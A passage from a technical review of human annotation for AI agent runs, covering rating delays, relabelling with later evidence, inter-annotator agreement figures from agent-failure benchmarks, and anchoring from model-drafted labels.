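Individual delays varied widely around the averages. For one moment, valence delays ranged from 1.40 to 9.92 seconds, and some annotators didn't respond to some moments at all. Delays also varied more across moments for the same person than across people for the same moment, although five moments are a small sample. Correcting for each annotator's typical delay would therefore only partly align ratings with events.

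Half of the speaking turns in these recordings lasted less than 2.76 seconds, so with a delay of a few seconds, a typical rating arrived after the turn it described had ended. A robot acting ten times a second would take 30 more actions during a three-second delay. With TAMER's Mountain Car settings, the action that the trainer was judging would get no credit after that delay.

### Estimating the delay from the data

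Measuring each response by hand is slow, so researchers usually look for the time shift that makes the ratings fit the recording best. Mariooryad and Busso did this with mutual information, a measure of how much one signal reveals about another:

estimated delay = the shift *τ* that maximises *I*(facial movements; ratings moved earlier by *τ*)

Software tracked 20 facial movements and three head angles. The researchers tested delays from 0 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.04 seconds and took the earliest peak, to favour shorter delays. Across all annotators, the estimated delays were between four and six seconds. The average estimate for each of the eight annotators ranged from 2.3 to 9.8 seconds.

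A search like this always returns a delay, even when the evidence for it is poor. The same method gave delays of about 1 second for ratings of how predictable the speaker's situation seemed and about 10 seconds for ratings of how powerful the speaker seemed. But facial movements carried very little information about either rating, so Mariooryad and Busso excluded both scales from the rest of their analysis.

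They then tested whether the corrections helped software recognise emotions. In one test, the software sorted speaking turns into two groups, based on activation and valence together. Using facial movements, it got 55.8% right with uncorrected ratings, 63.0% with the estimated delay and 63.1% with a constant three-second shift. Results differed between tests, but on average the three-second shift did about as well as the more elaborate methods. This is probably because mutual information barely changed between three seconds and the best shift, so finding the exact peak could add little.

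Each shift also changed the test ratings that the software had to predict. The higher scores therefore show that the corrected ratings matched the behaviour on screen better, but not that annotators had judged the emotions correctly.

Other teams choose the shift that lets a model predict the ratings most accurately. They often measure accuracy with the concordance correlation coefficient. For predicted ratings *x* and human ratings *y*:

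concordance = 2 × covariance(*x*, *y*) ÷ [variance(*x*) + variance(*y*) + (mean(*x*) − mean(*y*))²]

It equals 1 only if the two curves have the same shape, size and level. Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, describe one team that searched this way for the best shift between 0.04 and 10 seconds. Another team tuned the shift to reduce prediction error and settled on 4 seconds for arousal and 2 seconds for valence. Khorram and colleagues got their own best results at 2.4 seconds for arousal and 2 seconds for valence, though the valence results were nearly the same anywhere between 2 and 3.2 seconds.

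These numbers are the shifts that suit a particular model, which isn't quite the same as how long people took to rate an event. For example, Khorram and colleagues' test model looked at two seconds of sound at a time, so it could probably compensate for some of the delay without a shift.

### Networks that learn a variable delay

Since delays vary within a recording, Khorram and colleagues built a neural network that learns several delays. It sorts moments of speech into overlapping groups by how they sound. It learns one emotion prediction and one delay for each group, then takes a weighted average of the delayed predictions. The delays start at random values between 0 and 20 seconds and change during training along with the rest of the network. When the researchers started them at negative values, which would mean people rated events before they happened, training tended to make them positive.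 This suggests the network was picking up real human delay.

The network needed at least 8 groups for arousal and 16 for valence to perform best, and delays longer than 7.5 seconds didn't help. Laughter needed shorter delays than other speech, perhaps because it is easier to interpret. In one of the two datasets, concordance was 0.02 higher for arousal and 0.056 higher for valence than with the team's earlier network. Both gains were barely statistically significant, and the two networks also differed in other ways.

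*Introducing CALMED* (2023), which describes a dataset of emotions in children with autism, uses one of the simpler methods, a constant delay of one second. Its software divides each video into 200-millisecond windows and moves the start of every emotion label back by five windows. A project with one kind of recording can reasonably start with a constant shift, preferably one based on measurements of its raters.

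### Calibration clips

Vargas-Quiros, Cabrera-Quiros and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance*, took such a measurement for every annotator. They asked 48 people to hold down a key whenever a particular person at a networking event was laughing. The annotators worked from clips of about seven seconds, with sound, video or both.

At six points in each session, the researchers inserted a calibration clip that was the same for everyone. They had already marked exactly when the laugh in it began and ended. They compared each annotator's key presses with those times to calculate that person's average delay, then moved all of the person's other labels earlier by that amount.

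Precise timing mattered because the average laugh lasted only 1.14 seconds. A label of the right length that arrives half a second late shares 0.64 seconds with the laugh, and the two together cover 1.64 seconds, so the overlap is 39%. If the label is one second late, the overlap is less than 7%.

In a simpler test, annotators also held down the key whenever a circle was on the screen. Their timing was much more consistent for circles than for laughs. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues concluded that the variation for laughs came mostly from perception, since annotators may disagree about when a laugh starts. The ends of laughs were even harder to mark because a laugh often fades into speech. Calibrating for each person's average delay doesn't resolve disagreement about when an event begins.

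The method takes little effort and doesn't rely on a model to estimate the delay. It needs events with a known start, and the calibration clips should be about as difficult as the real ones. Otherwise the measured delay is for an easier task. *Knowing Your Annotator*, by Barthet, Pinitas and colleagues, proposes a related check that tests people on simple sights and sounds before a long annotation task, but to find unreliable annotators rather than to correct their timing.

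### What changes with text and tool calls

These measurements come from people watching faces, laughter and simple games, so the numbers don't apply to an agent that works in text. An annotator has to read a step before judging it. Someone who reads 200 words a minute needs three minutes for 600 words of program output, and an agent that takes a step every ten seconds will have taken 18 more steps by then.

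Reading time also varies far more than reaction time. A one-line error message might take two seconds to read and a long code change several minutes, so shifting every rating by the same amount would not correct for both delays. People skim familiar output and reread confusing passages, so the number of words on the screen might give only a rough estimate of the delay.

An easier solution is to let annotators click on the step they are judging, which attaches the label to the right step no matter when they click. Labels also require no delay correction when expert annotators assign them to steps in a written log, as Fan and colleagues' annotators did. Much of the work on reaction delay is therefore unnecessary for text agents, unless annotators rate a moving stream with a slider or a pair of keys.

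Reaction delay still matters if the annotator is supposed to intervene. A command that deletes files can finish before anyone has read it. Pausing the agent until the annotator has finished reading solves this, but pausing at every step would make a long run extremely slow, so it makes sense to pause only before actions that would be hard to undo. A developer could also apply the calibration idea here, by inserting steps with obvious, known errors and measuring how long annotators take to stop the run and how often they miss the error.

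Pausing doesn't remove recognition delay, because the log at step 12 contains no evidence of damage. Someone with access to the code could shorten the delay by searching for other uses of the helper function or by running all the tests immediately. Either check would produce new evidence, but would take much more work than reading the log.

The time until a failure becomes obvious is a poor measure of recognition delay, because earlier evidence may have gone unnoticed. Most of the failed runs traced in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* contained such evidence.

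### Why shifting labels can't fix recognition delay

A time shift assumes that the annotator judged correctly but recorded the judgment late. This is true of the key press at 313 seconds. Moving it back three seconds puts it at the end of step 31, when the annotator saw the failed tests.

At step 12, by contrast, the live annotator mistook the harmful edit for progress and would probably have pressed "good" soon after it. Moving that rating a few seconds earlier would only attach the wrong rating to the edit more precisely.

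A much larger shift could move the "bad" rating from step 31 to step 12, but it would also move every other rating. The table shows what happens if the annotator presses "good" after steps 12 and 36 and "bad" after step 31, each with a three-second delay.

| Treatment | Step 12: harmful edit | Step 31: tests reveal the damage | Step 36: repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift back by 3 seconds | Good | Bad | Good |
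| Shift back by 193 seconds | Bad | No rating | No rating |
| Relabel with later evidence | Bad | Good | Good |

The larger shift assigns the praise for the repair to step 17 and the original praise for step 12 to a time before the run began. Choosing a shift of 193 seconds would require already knowing that step 12 was the cause. Another error in the same run might show up after two steps, so no single shift would work for both.

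Spreading the rating over a wide window, as Deep TAMER did for Bowling, doesn't help much either. If the blame is divided equally among steps 12 to 31, the harmful edit gets 5% of it, and the other 95% goes to 19 steps that didn't cause the damage, including the sensible decision to run the tests. A network with variable delays could do better only if the trajectory contained evidence of which delay to use, and using that evidence would amount to tracing the error to its source.

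### Relabelling with later evidence

Relabelling means changing the labels of earlier steps when new evidence appears. In the invented run, the agent traces the damage to the helper by step 35. An annotator who reads that far can change step 12 from good to bad and mark the test run as a good step. The annotator needs to reread only the steps that the new evidence concerns.

The revised labels can also help a reward model recognise similar mistakes sooner. Suppose a training set contains 100 edits to shared functions, and later evidence shows that 20 of them caused damage. Annotators relabel those 20 as −1 and leave the other 80 at +1. A model that can't distinguish the edits will learn to predict the average, 0.6. Suppose also that the agent searched for other uses of the function before 50 of the edits, and that all 20 damaging edits were among the other 50. A model whose input shows whether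 the agent searched will learn to predict 1.0 for edits after a search and 0.2 for edits without one. It can then give a risky edit at step 12 a low score before any test has failed.

Relabelling works only if the steps before an error contain some clue to it. If harmful and harmless edits look identical when the agent makes them, more relabelling won't help the model distinguish them.

Relabelling also changes the annotator's question from whether an edit was reasonable at the time to whether it caused damage, which depends on later evidence. Rahman and colleagues' definition of an error depends on the first question. An annotator who knows about the damage may find it hard to answer that question fairly, because knowing the outcome tends to make a mistake look obvious.

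When later evidence changes the rating of an earlier step, it is better to add the revised label than to overwrite the original, and to record the step at which the evidence appeared. A developer could then train a reward model on the revised labels, but test a live monitor only on errors that it had enough evidence to detect. The gap between the rated step and the step at which the evidence appeared would also directly measure recognition delay.

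Some evidence never appears in the trajectory. If the agent had run only the date test and stopped at step 30, the log would contain no sign of the broken helper, and an annotator reading the whole recording would still approve of step 12. To correct that label, someone would have to run the remaining tests, or connect a complaint that a user made weeks later to a run that everyone had counted as a success.

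## How far annotators agree about individual steps

A rating attached to the right step is useful only if another competent person would have rated that step similarly. Most figures on agreement come from text-based agents, where annotators read a log at their own pace.

### Two experts on every step

*AgentProcessBench* has the most detailed figures for ordinary steps. Fan and colleagues took 200 tasks, 50 from each of four existing test sets, and ran five AI models on each task, which produced the 1,000 runs and 8,509 steps. Two of the test sets, HotpotQA and GAIA, ask questions that take research to answer. BFCL tests whether agents call software tools correctly, and τ²-Bench simulates customer-service conversations in which the agent has to follow a company's policies.

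Every annotator had a computer science degree and at least a year's experience with language models, and had passed a qualifying test. Two annotators independently labelled each run, with access to official solutions and labels from three AI models, then discussed their differences until they agreed. Before the discussion, they gave the same label to 89.1% of steps (kappa = 0.767).

Because the labels were unevenly distributed, chance alone would have produced agreement on as many as 53% of steps. Based on the shares reported for each test set, about 63% of the final labels were +1, 32% were −1 and 5% were 0. Two people who labelled steps at random in those proportions would agree on 0.63² + 0.32² + 0.05² = 50% of them.

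Raw agreement overstates reliability most when one label dominates. In successful BFCL runs, 92% of steps are +1, so labelling at random in the same proportions would produce about 85% agreement. Raw agreement of 89.1% on those runs would mean a kappa of only 0.29. On failed GAIA runs, where the labels are more mixed, the same agreement would mean a kappa of 0.79. Fan and colleagues report a single figure for all runs, which could hide such differences.

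*AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of agents on reasoning problems, shows the same effect in real data. It compared an AI model's error labels with those of two human annotators. Raw agreement averaged 88.0%, almost the same as in Fan and colleagues' study, but kappa was only 0.538. By these figures, chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement.

Kappa can also overstate agreement. Failed runs contain far more −1 labels than successful ones. Suppose two people knew only which test set a run came from and whether it succeeded, and labelled its steps at random in the usual proportions for such runs. They would agree on about 61% of steps and get a kappa of about 0.2. Part of the kappa of 0.767 may therefore come from knowing how the run ended.

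The overall figure is also a poor measure of agreement on neutral steps, because there are so few of them. If two annotators each marked 5% of steps as neutral and never chose the same step, they could still agree on 90% of all steps. Agreement on neutral steps was probably better than that, but they seem to be the hardest kind to label. AI models tested against the human labels also did worst on them. Fan and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity, since the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later.

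### How labelling rules produce agreement

Under Fan and colleagues' rules, reasonable exploration gets a neutral label, and a −1 for a mistake carries forward to the steps that depend on it (error propagation). These two rules affect agreement in different ways.

Suppose that at step 6 of the 40-step run, the coding agent reads a file that turns out to have nothing to do with dates. An annotator could label the step 0, because it was reasonable and changed nothing, or +1, because the definition of +1 includes information that "meaningfully reduces task uncertainty" and ruling out a file does that to some extent. The neutral label avoids punishing exploration, but it also means that many of the first 11 steps could be labeled either 0 or +1.

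The error propagation rule instead gives annotators fewer decisions to disagree on. Suppose two annotators agree that the edit at step 12 was wrong. If they judge each of the next 23 steps separately, they have to decide how useful every search and rewrite was, and they will sometimes differ. Under the rule, both can mark every step from 12 to 35 as −1. The table illustrates the effect with invented numbers.

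| | Each step judged alone | With error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Same label on steps 12 to 35 | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Same label on the other steps | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Overall agreement | 80% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The first kappa is calculated on the assumption that each annotator gives +1 to 28 steps, 0 to 11 and −1 to one. For the second, the assumed counts are 13 steps at +1, 3 at 0 and 24 at −1. Kappa rises even though the annotators understand the run no better than before. They made one shared decision about step 12, and the rule copied it 23 times. Kappa doesn't remove the agreement this creates, because it corrects only for the agreement that random labelling would produce.

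The rule can also turn one disagreement into many. If the second annotator thinks the edit was reasonable given what the agent knew, and sees nothing else wrong before the repair, the two will disagree on all 24 steps and overall agreement will fall to 35%. Since one judgment can affect so many labels, the 8,509 labels contain far fewer independent judgments, and the kappa is less precise than it would be if each step had been judged independently.

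Annotators also have to agree on where the effects of an error end. In the example, one annotator might stop giving −1 after step 30, because running all the tests was sensible and didn't rely on the broken helper. Another might continue to step 35, just before the repair.

Some evidence suggests that people find this judgment difficult. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three trained computer science students classified 331 errors by whether the agent repaired the error, relied on it later, or left it alone without harm. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.378.

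Some rules leave annotators nothing to judge. Fan and colleagues instructed AI models doing the same task to give +1 whenever the agent opens a conversation with a greeting. If the human annotators followed that rule too, they would have agreed on every opening greeting, whatever they thought of the agent.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Other studies ask annotators to pick out one step in each failed run. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. Annotators start from the failing test and trace back through the decisions that led to it, and the earliest of these is the "error-critical" step. Two annotators independently labelled a random 15% of the runs, and their kappa for this step was 0.73.

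The kappa of 0.73 is close to Fan and colleagues' 0.767, but it reflects a very different level of raw agreement. Two people who each picked one step at random from a 40-step run would match only once in 40 attempts, so chance accounts for almost none of the agreement. The kappa therefore implies that the annotators chose the same step in roughly three-quarters of the runs.

Several features of the study made agreement easier. Working backwards gave both annotators the same starting point and the same direction. They could consult the correct solution and run the code. They were also the paper's authors, so they probably understood the guidelines better than hired annotators would. The guidelines required them to label ambiguous steps incorrect. Even so, the paper warns that the labels depend on interpretation, especially in long runs that mix exploration with changes to the code.

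The 40-step run would have no error-critical step under this scheme, because it succeeded. An annotator would probably mark the edit at step 12 as trial and error, since the agent later undid the damage. If the run had stopped at step 31 with the tests failing, annotators could trace the failure to the helper and then to step 12, and two annotators would have a good chance of agreeing that step 12 was error-critical.

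Agreement seems to be lower when several agents work together. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators had an alpha of 0.72 for the agent responsible for a failure and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the cases until they were unanimous, so the published labels don't show the initial disagreement.

Annotators also doubt some of their own labels. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts each marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious. In principle, the decisive step is the earliest one where a correct action would have turned failure into success. But the experts only read the logs, so they had to imagine what would have happened.

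Finding every error may be even harder than finding the decisive one. Qi and colleagues' three students also checked 1,373 steps from 50 failed runs for any mistake. They had to cite specific evidence for each one, and the researchers rejected vague reasons such as the agent seeming off track. The students agreed with a kappa of 0.538. The researchers then kept only the 381 errors that all three students had marked, an average of more than seven per run.

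### Longer runs

Most runs in *AgentProcessBench* are short. Successful HotpotQA runs average 2.7 steps, and even failed τ²-Bench runs average only 15.8. The agreement figures therefore provide little evidence about how well annotators would agree on a run of 40 steps, and even less about a run of several hundred.

Studies that measure human agreement at different run lengths are hard to find. The closest comparison comes from Qi and colleagues, who had three annotators choose the critical step in two sets of failed runs. Kappa was 0.91 for 400 customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for 86 coding runs, which averaged 120 steps.

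The second figure is too high because the researchers dropped 24 of their 110 coding runs, those in which no two annotators chose the same step. In the 86 runs they kept, any two annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Over all 110, the rate would be 0.667 × 86 ÷ 110, or about 52%. It also follows that all three annotators agreed in about 43 runs, or 39% of the 110.

Length may not be the only reason for the drop, because coding runs are also more technical than customer-service conversations. Within each of Fan and colleagues' test sets, AI models' success at finding the first error that the human annotators had marked also fell, by 11 to 22 percentage points, on the longest quarter of runs. The models may struggle with long logs, but the human labels could also be less reliable there.

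### When annotators review existing labels

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a widely used collection of 148 agent runs, reports no kappa. It divides each run into spans, which are recorded units of activity such as a call to a model or a tool. Four annotators with software experience found errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans. Reviewers then checked 63 runs and changed 5.63% of the spans in the coding runs and 5.31% in the research runs. Deshpande and colleagues describe these low rates of change as high agreement between annotators.

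A reviewer's agreement with the first annotator is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who label the same run independently. A reviewer starts from somebody else's answer and needs a reason to change it. If the first annotator missed an error, nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look for it.

The percentages also include the many spans that contain no error. The reviewers changed about 62 of 1,141 spans. At the collection's average error rate, about 330 of the 1,141 would contain errors. If every change involved one of these, the reviewers changed nearly a fifth of the spans with errors.

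Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, later found mistakes and inconsistencies in the labels. In one run, an agent kept calling a page-scrolling tool with malformed instructions. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in steps 4 and 5 but to the model's span in steps 6 and 7, although the cause was the same each time. Either choice is defensible, but an automatic judge that consistently followed one of them would lose points.

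The error categories also overlap. One span has both the "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance" labels because the agent skipped a search it was supposed to make. A count of errors by category would therefore include the skipped search twice.

In a third example, the annotator wrongly claims that an agent wasted resources by repeatedly calling a search tool with an empty query. The log shows two searches, both with non-empty queries. The first failed because its query was too specific. The agent then followed the error message's advice to try a broader query and got nine results. Under Fan and colleagues' definitions, the second search would probably score +1.

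Madvil and colleagues don't estimate how common such mistakes are. They work for Deepchecks and were testing its evaluation software on *TRAIL*, so they had an interest in finding faults in the dataset's labels. But they quote the logs, so their examples are easy to check. *TRAIL*'s reviewers also changed the wasted resources category more often than any other in the coding runs, so annotators may have found it particularly hard to apply.

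*Failure as a Process* (2026) used a more demanding review for command-line coding agents. An AI model drafted the labels for every failed run, and two people independently checked and finalised them. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. Two independent reviews are better evidence than one, but both people started from the same draft, so they could agree simply by leaving it unchanged.

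### Why the figures are hard to compare

Similar agreement scores can come from quite different tasks. Annotators in *Counsel* (2026) reached an alpha of about 0.78 when judging AI-written critiques of agents' work. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether agents operating desktop computers had completed their tasks. They agreed on 89.2% to 98.6% of runs, depending on the agent, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88.

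| Study | What people decided | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | +1, 0 or −1 | Step | Kappa 0.767 |
| Qi and colleagues | Whether the step contains an error | Step | Kappa 0.538 |
| Qi and colleagues | Critical step, runs of about 29 steps | Run | Kappa 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues | Critical step, runs of about 120 steps | Run | Kappa 0.67, after exclusions |
| Li and colleagues (*CodeTracer*) | Error-critical step | Run | Kappa 0.73 |
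| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Decisive step | Run | Alpha 0.64 |
| *Failure as a Process* | Corrections to an AI model's draft | Run | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Corrections to another person's labels | Span | About 5% changed |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether the agent completed the task | Run | Kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |

The lowest kappa for whole runs is almost the same as Fan and colleagues' kappa for steps. But they used short runs and a rule that copies labels forward, so the similarity doesn't mean steps are as easy to judge as outcomes.

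Agreement also depends on the unit of comparison. If two annotators put the first mistake one step apart, Fan and colleagues' method may count one disagreement among many matching labels. In *CodeTracer*, the same difference counts as a disagreement about the whole run, even if one annotator chose the step where the agent planned a bad edit and the other chose the step where it made the edit. The annotators also ranged from undergraduates to the study's authors. For a fair comparison, the same people would have to label the same runs under each scheme.

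### Agreement and accuracy

Assuming each step has a correct label, at least one annotator is wrong whenever two disagree. Fan and colleagues' annotators initially disagreed on 10.9% of steps, so their average error rate was at least 5.45%. The true rate could be higher, because two annotators can make the same mistake. In the 40-step run, for example, two live annotators would probably both have approved the harmful edit at step 12.

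A shared rule can have the same effect. If two *CodeTracer* annotators were unsure about a harmless edit, both would call it incorrect because the guidelines told them to. Discussion doesn't solve the problem either, since annotators discuss only the steps they disagree about.

Testing whether annotations are accurate requires evidence beyond another person's opinion. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took 47 failed runs by a coding agent and rebuilt the computer's state at many points in each. They then let the agent continue from each point several times. The share of attempts that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success from that point, and the change in that chance across a step estimates the step's advantage.

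One human annotator and one AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, each looked for the first mistake in 30 of these runs, using Rahman and colleagues' rules. They gave exactly the same answer in 15 runs, a closer match than either had with any of the other AI judges. But when the researchers tested some of the labelled steps, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen at 5 of the 10 steps the human chose, or at 9 of the 12 the model chose.

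The human annotator's labels also tended to come too late. Of the 23 steps this person marked, 18 came after the largest drop in the agent's chance of success, and 10 of those came after that chance had fallen below 15%.

High agreement between judges can be misleading. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two closely related AI judges, gave the same answer in 52 of 57 runs, which would look excellent for two human annotators. But for each judge, 30 of 46 labels were on steps where the agent's chance of success didn't fall. Successful runs can contain real mistakes, but each judge reported one in 8 of 10 successful runs, while the human annotator reported one in only 1 of the 10.

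The human results come from one person and ten tested labels. Many of the estimates are based on about 16 attempts, so they could have missed small falls in the chance of success. The test also measures advantage, which is how much a step changes the agent's chance of success, rather than whether the step is correct. If an agent nearly always makes the harmful edit at step 12, its chance of success before that step already reflects the likely damage, so making the edit lowers it very little. An annotator who marks the edit as a mistake is still right about the code. That label could help teach the agent to edit more carefully, but it wouldn't show where this agent's chance of success fell.

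## Anchoring, hindsight and other biases in ratings

Anchoring occurs when an earlier number, draft label or story pulls a later judgment toward it. When someone annotates a long run, four things can anchor their ratings: their own previous rating, a label suggested by a model, the agent's account of its work, and the way the run ended.

### The previous rating

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, checked whether the judgment of one item affected the judgment of the next in three crowdsourced datasets. They found clear effects in both directions. A low-quality item could lower the next item's score, or raise it by making that item look better in comparison. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that judgments changed with the order in which people saw the items.

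Bias from earlier ratings is harder to show in agent runs. When items are unrelated, a correlation between neighbouring ratings suggests bias. But neighbouring steps of a run are alike, so even a perfect annotator's ratings would be correlated. Researchers can't shuffle the steps either, because annotators need the original order to follow the run.

A simple model shows what the bias could do to a progress curve. The weights are invented:

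new rating = 0.4 × true value + 0.6 × previous rating

Suppose true progress and the last rating are both 0.8, then the agent breaks something and true progress falls to 0.2. The next rating is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the two after that are 0.42 and 0.33. This pattern needs a different remedy from slow annotation, for the reasons shown in the table, although the two look alike on a graph.

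| Step | True progress | Rated two steps late | Anchored rating | Anchored rating, shifted back two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 19 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 21 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Shifting the late ratings back by two steps would correct them completely. The anchored annotator reacted at the right moment but too weakly, so shifting those ratings back would make progress seem to fall before anything had gone wrong.

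If the weights are known, a developer can undo the anchoring by calculating the true value as (new rating − 0.6 × previous rating) ÷ 0.4. For the first rating after the fall, this gives (0.56 − 0.48) ÷ 0.4 = 0.2. The calculation also magnifies random error, so an error of 0.05 in the new rating becomes an error of 0.125 in the result.

Researchers could estimate the weights by having two groups join a run at the same step, one with the slider already at 0.8 and the other with it at 0.2. If their average ratings were 0.56 and 0.20, the 0.36 difference in ratings divided by the 0.60 difference in starting positions would imply a weight of 0.6 on the previous number. If there were a contrast effect, the group that started lower would instead give the higher ratings.

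Anchoring is most worrying when the harm is brief. If true progress fell from 0.8 to 0.2 for a single step and then recovered, the anchored ratings for those two steps would be 0.56 and 0.66, so a drop of 0.6 would look like a drop of 0.24.

Preventing the problem is probably better than correcting it. The software could hide the previous rating, or ask for separate judgments at scattered points in a recording instead of one continuous curve. Asking annotators to mark finished subtasks and visible failures should also leave less room for anchoring than a slider does. These remedies are plausible, but the evidence for sequence effects comes from other kinds of annotation. Hiding earlier ratings could also make an annotator's scale less consistent, since people use those ratings to remember what 0.6 meant.

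### A draft label from a model

Labelling thousands of steps from scratch is slow, so many projects give annotators a model's labels to start from. Fan and colleagues did this after pilot studies showed that people labelled complicated tool-using runs inconsistently. Their annotators could see labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and were told to verify every step independently. The final human labels matched the three models' labels only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, which Fan and colleagues took as a sign that the annotators had judged independently.

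That argument lacks a baseline for how often annotators would agree with the model without seeing its labels. Suppose they would agree on 60% of steps. If they saw the labels and switched to the model's answer on a quarter of the steps where they would have disagreed, agreement would rise to 70%. Agreement would also be 70% if they ignored the labels and reached the same answer as the model that often on their own. The published range is consistent with both cases.

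In the same study, Fan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, whose labels the annotators never saw, matched the final labels on 78.3% of steps. The annotators had seen labels from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which matched on 70.1% and 71.4%. If the annotators had mostly copied those labels, the two models should have scored higher than Gemini. Heavy copying is therefore unlikely, although Gemini could be a good enough judge to outscore them despite a smaller bias in their favour.

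Fan and colleagues also had a separate group relabel 100 runs without any model labels. This group matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement between the original annotators. Disagreement was nearly half again as high, at 15.9% rather than 10.9%. Fan and colleagues concluded that the model labels had probably made the work easier without adding much systematic bias.

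That may be right, but two annotators who lean towards the same model will also agree with each other more often. The second group was also made up of different people, which could explain part of the drop. The second group's rate of agreement with the three models would be better evidence. If that rate was about 70%, the original annotators probably weren't anchored, but if it was much lower, they probably were.

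#### Two protocols that can't be compared directly

Comparing a project that used drafts with one that didn't may not give a reliable estimate of the size of anchoring. In *Failure as a Process*, the two reviewers started from drafts by Claude Opus 4.6 and had kappas of 0.78 to 0.94.

Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, wanted to avoid anchoring. Their dataset, Trajel, contains 225 runs by agents answering questions about industrial equipment. A model judge and one human reviewer per run each decided whether the agent had hallucinated, which in this study included skipping a required step or answering a different question. The judge and reviewer agreed on whether the agent had hallucinated in 78.6% of runs (kappa 0.456). A stricter agreement rate, which apparently also requires matching type and location, was 64.9% for one pool of reviewers and 59.7% for the other.

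The difference between these results doesn't measure anchoring. The high kappas compare two people with each other, while Trajel's figures compare a person with a model. The studies also used different tasks, labels and models, and a kappa can't be subtracted from a percentage. Trajel also wasn't completely blind, because the reviewers' PDF included the model's verdict, which they were supposed to ignore at first.

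People can agree with each other more than with a model even when they haven't seen the model's ratings. *Poli-Bias* (2026) ran a blind study in which people and AI judges scored pairs of model outputs about international conflicts. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. On randomly chosen pairs, kappa was 0.81 between the annotators and 0.69 between the annotators and Claude. On pairs selected for disagreement, it was 0.67 between the annotators and 0.24 between the annotators and Claude.

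Comparisons within one project can also mislead. For *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight annotators relabelled data without seeing an AI judge's output, and the results changed sharply. But the annotators had brief instructions, while the judge had a detailed scoring guide with examples, so the researchers don't attribute the change to anchoring alone. The annotators also agreed little with one another (kappa = 0.135).

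#### Controlled comparisons

Better evidence comes from studies that vary only the suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quote, either with no help or after seeing tags from a model. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts each assign topics to two interview transcripts, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without.

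| Measure | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 tags that at least three of five people also chose (Schroeder and colleagues) | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4 tags that all five people also chose (Schroeder and colleagues) | 8% | 28–38% |
| Seconds per quote (Schroeder and colleagues) | 54 | 66–79 |
| Kappa between expert and model (Choi and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Words per minute (Choi and colleagues) | 96 | 225 |

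In the larger study, a majority of unassisted annotators would have rejected 60% of GPT-4's tags. Among annotators who saw the tags, a majority rejected only 13% to 19%, so seeing them cut rejections by roughly 70% to 80%. Telling people that the tags came from an AI made little difference. Annotators who saw the tags were no faster, but they also had to rate how helpful the tags were.

The shift changed the apparent findings. Annotators applied the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. GPT-4's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false tags, also rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against the labels it had influenced. A benchmark for step labels could similarly overstate the accuracy of the model that drafted them.

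Both studies involved tasks with several defensible answers. Some step labels are like that, such as whether reading an irrelevant file counts as progress, but others are closer to matters of fact. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a more factual task, in which 2,784 people checked figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Of the errors the researchers had planted, people caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the annotation rules to recognise.

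Everyone in that experiment saw a draft, so it measures how well people correct drafts rather than how strongly drafts influence them. The pattern is still discouraging for agent runs, because a malformed command resembles a mistyped figure, but judging whether an edit to a shared helper function was reasonable requires applying a rule. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a draft rejected fewer drafts, correct and incorrect ones alike.

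The simplest remedy for anchoring is to ask annotators for a judgment before showing them the model's label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels text by attributes of the speaker, did this for that reason. In a set of texts selected because people and the model had disagreed, the original human labels were usually right but often missed about half of the cases that belonged in a category. Showing the model's labels afterwards helped correct some of these omissions.

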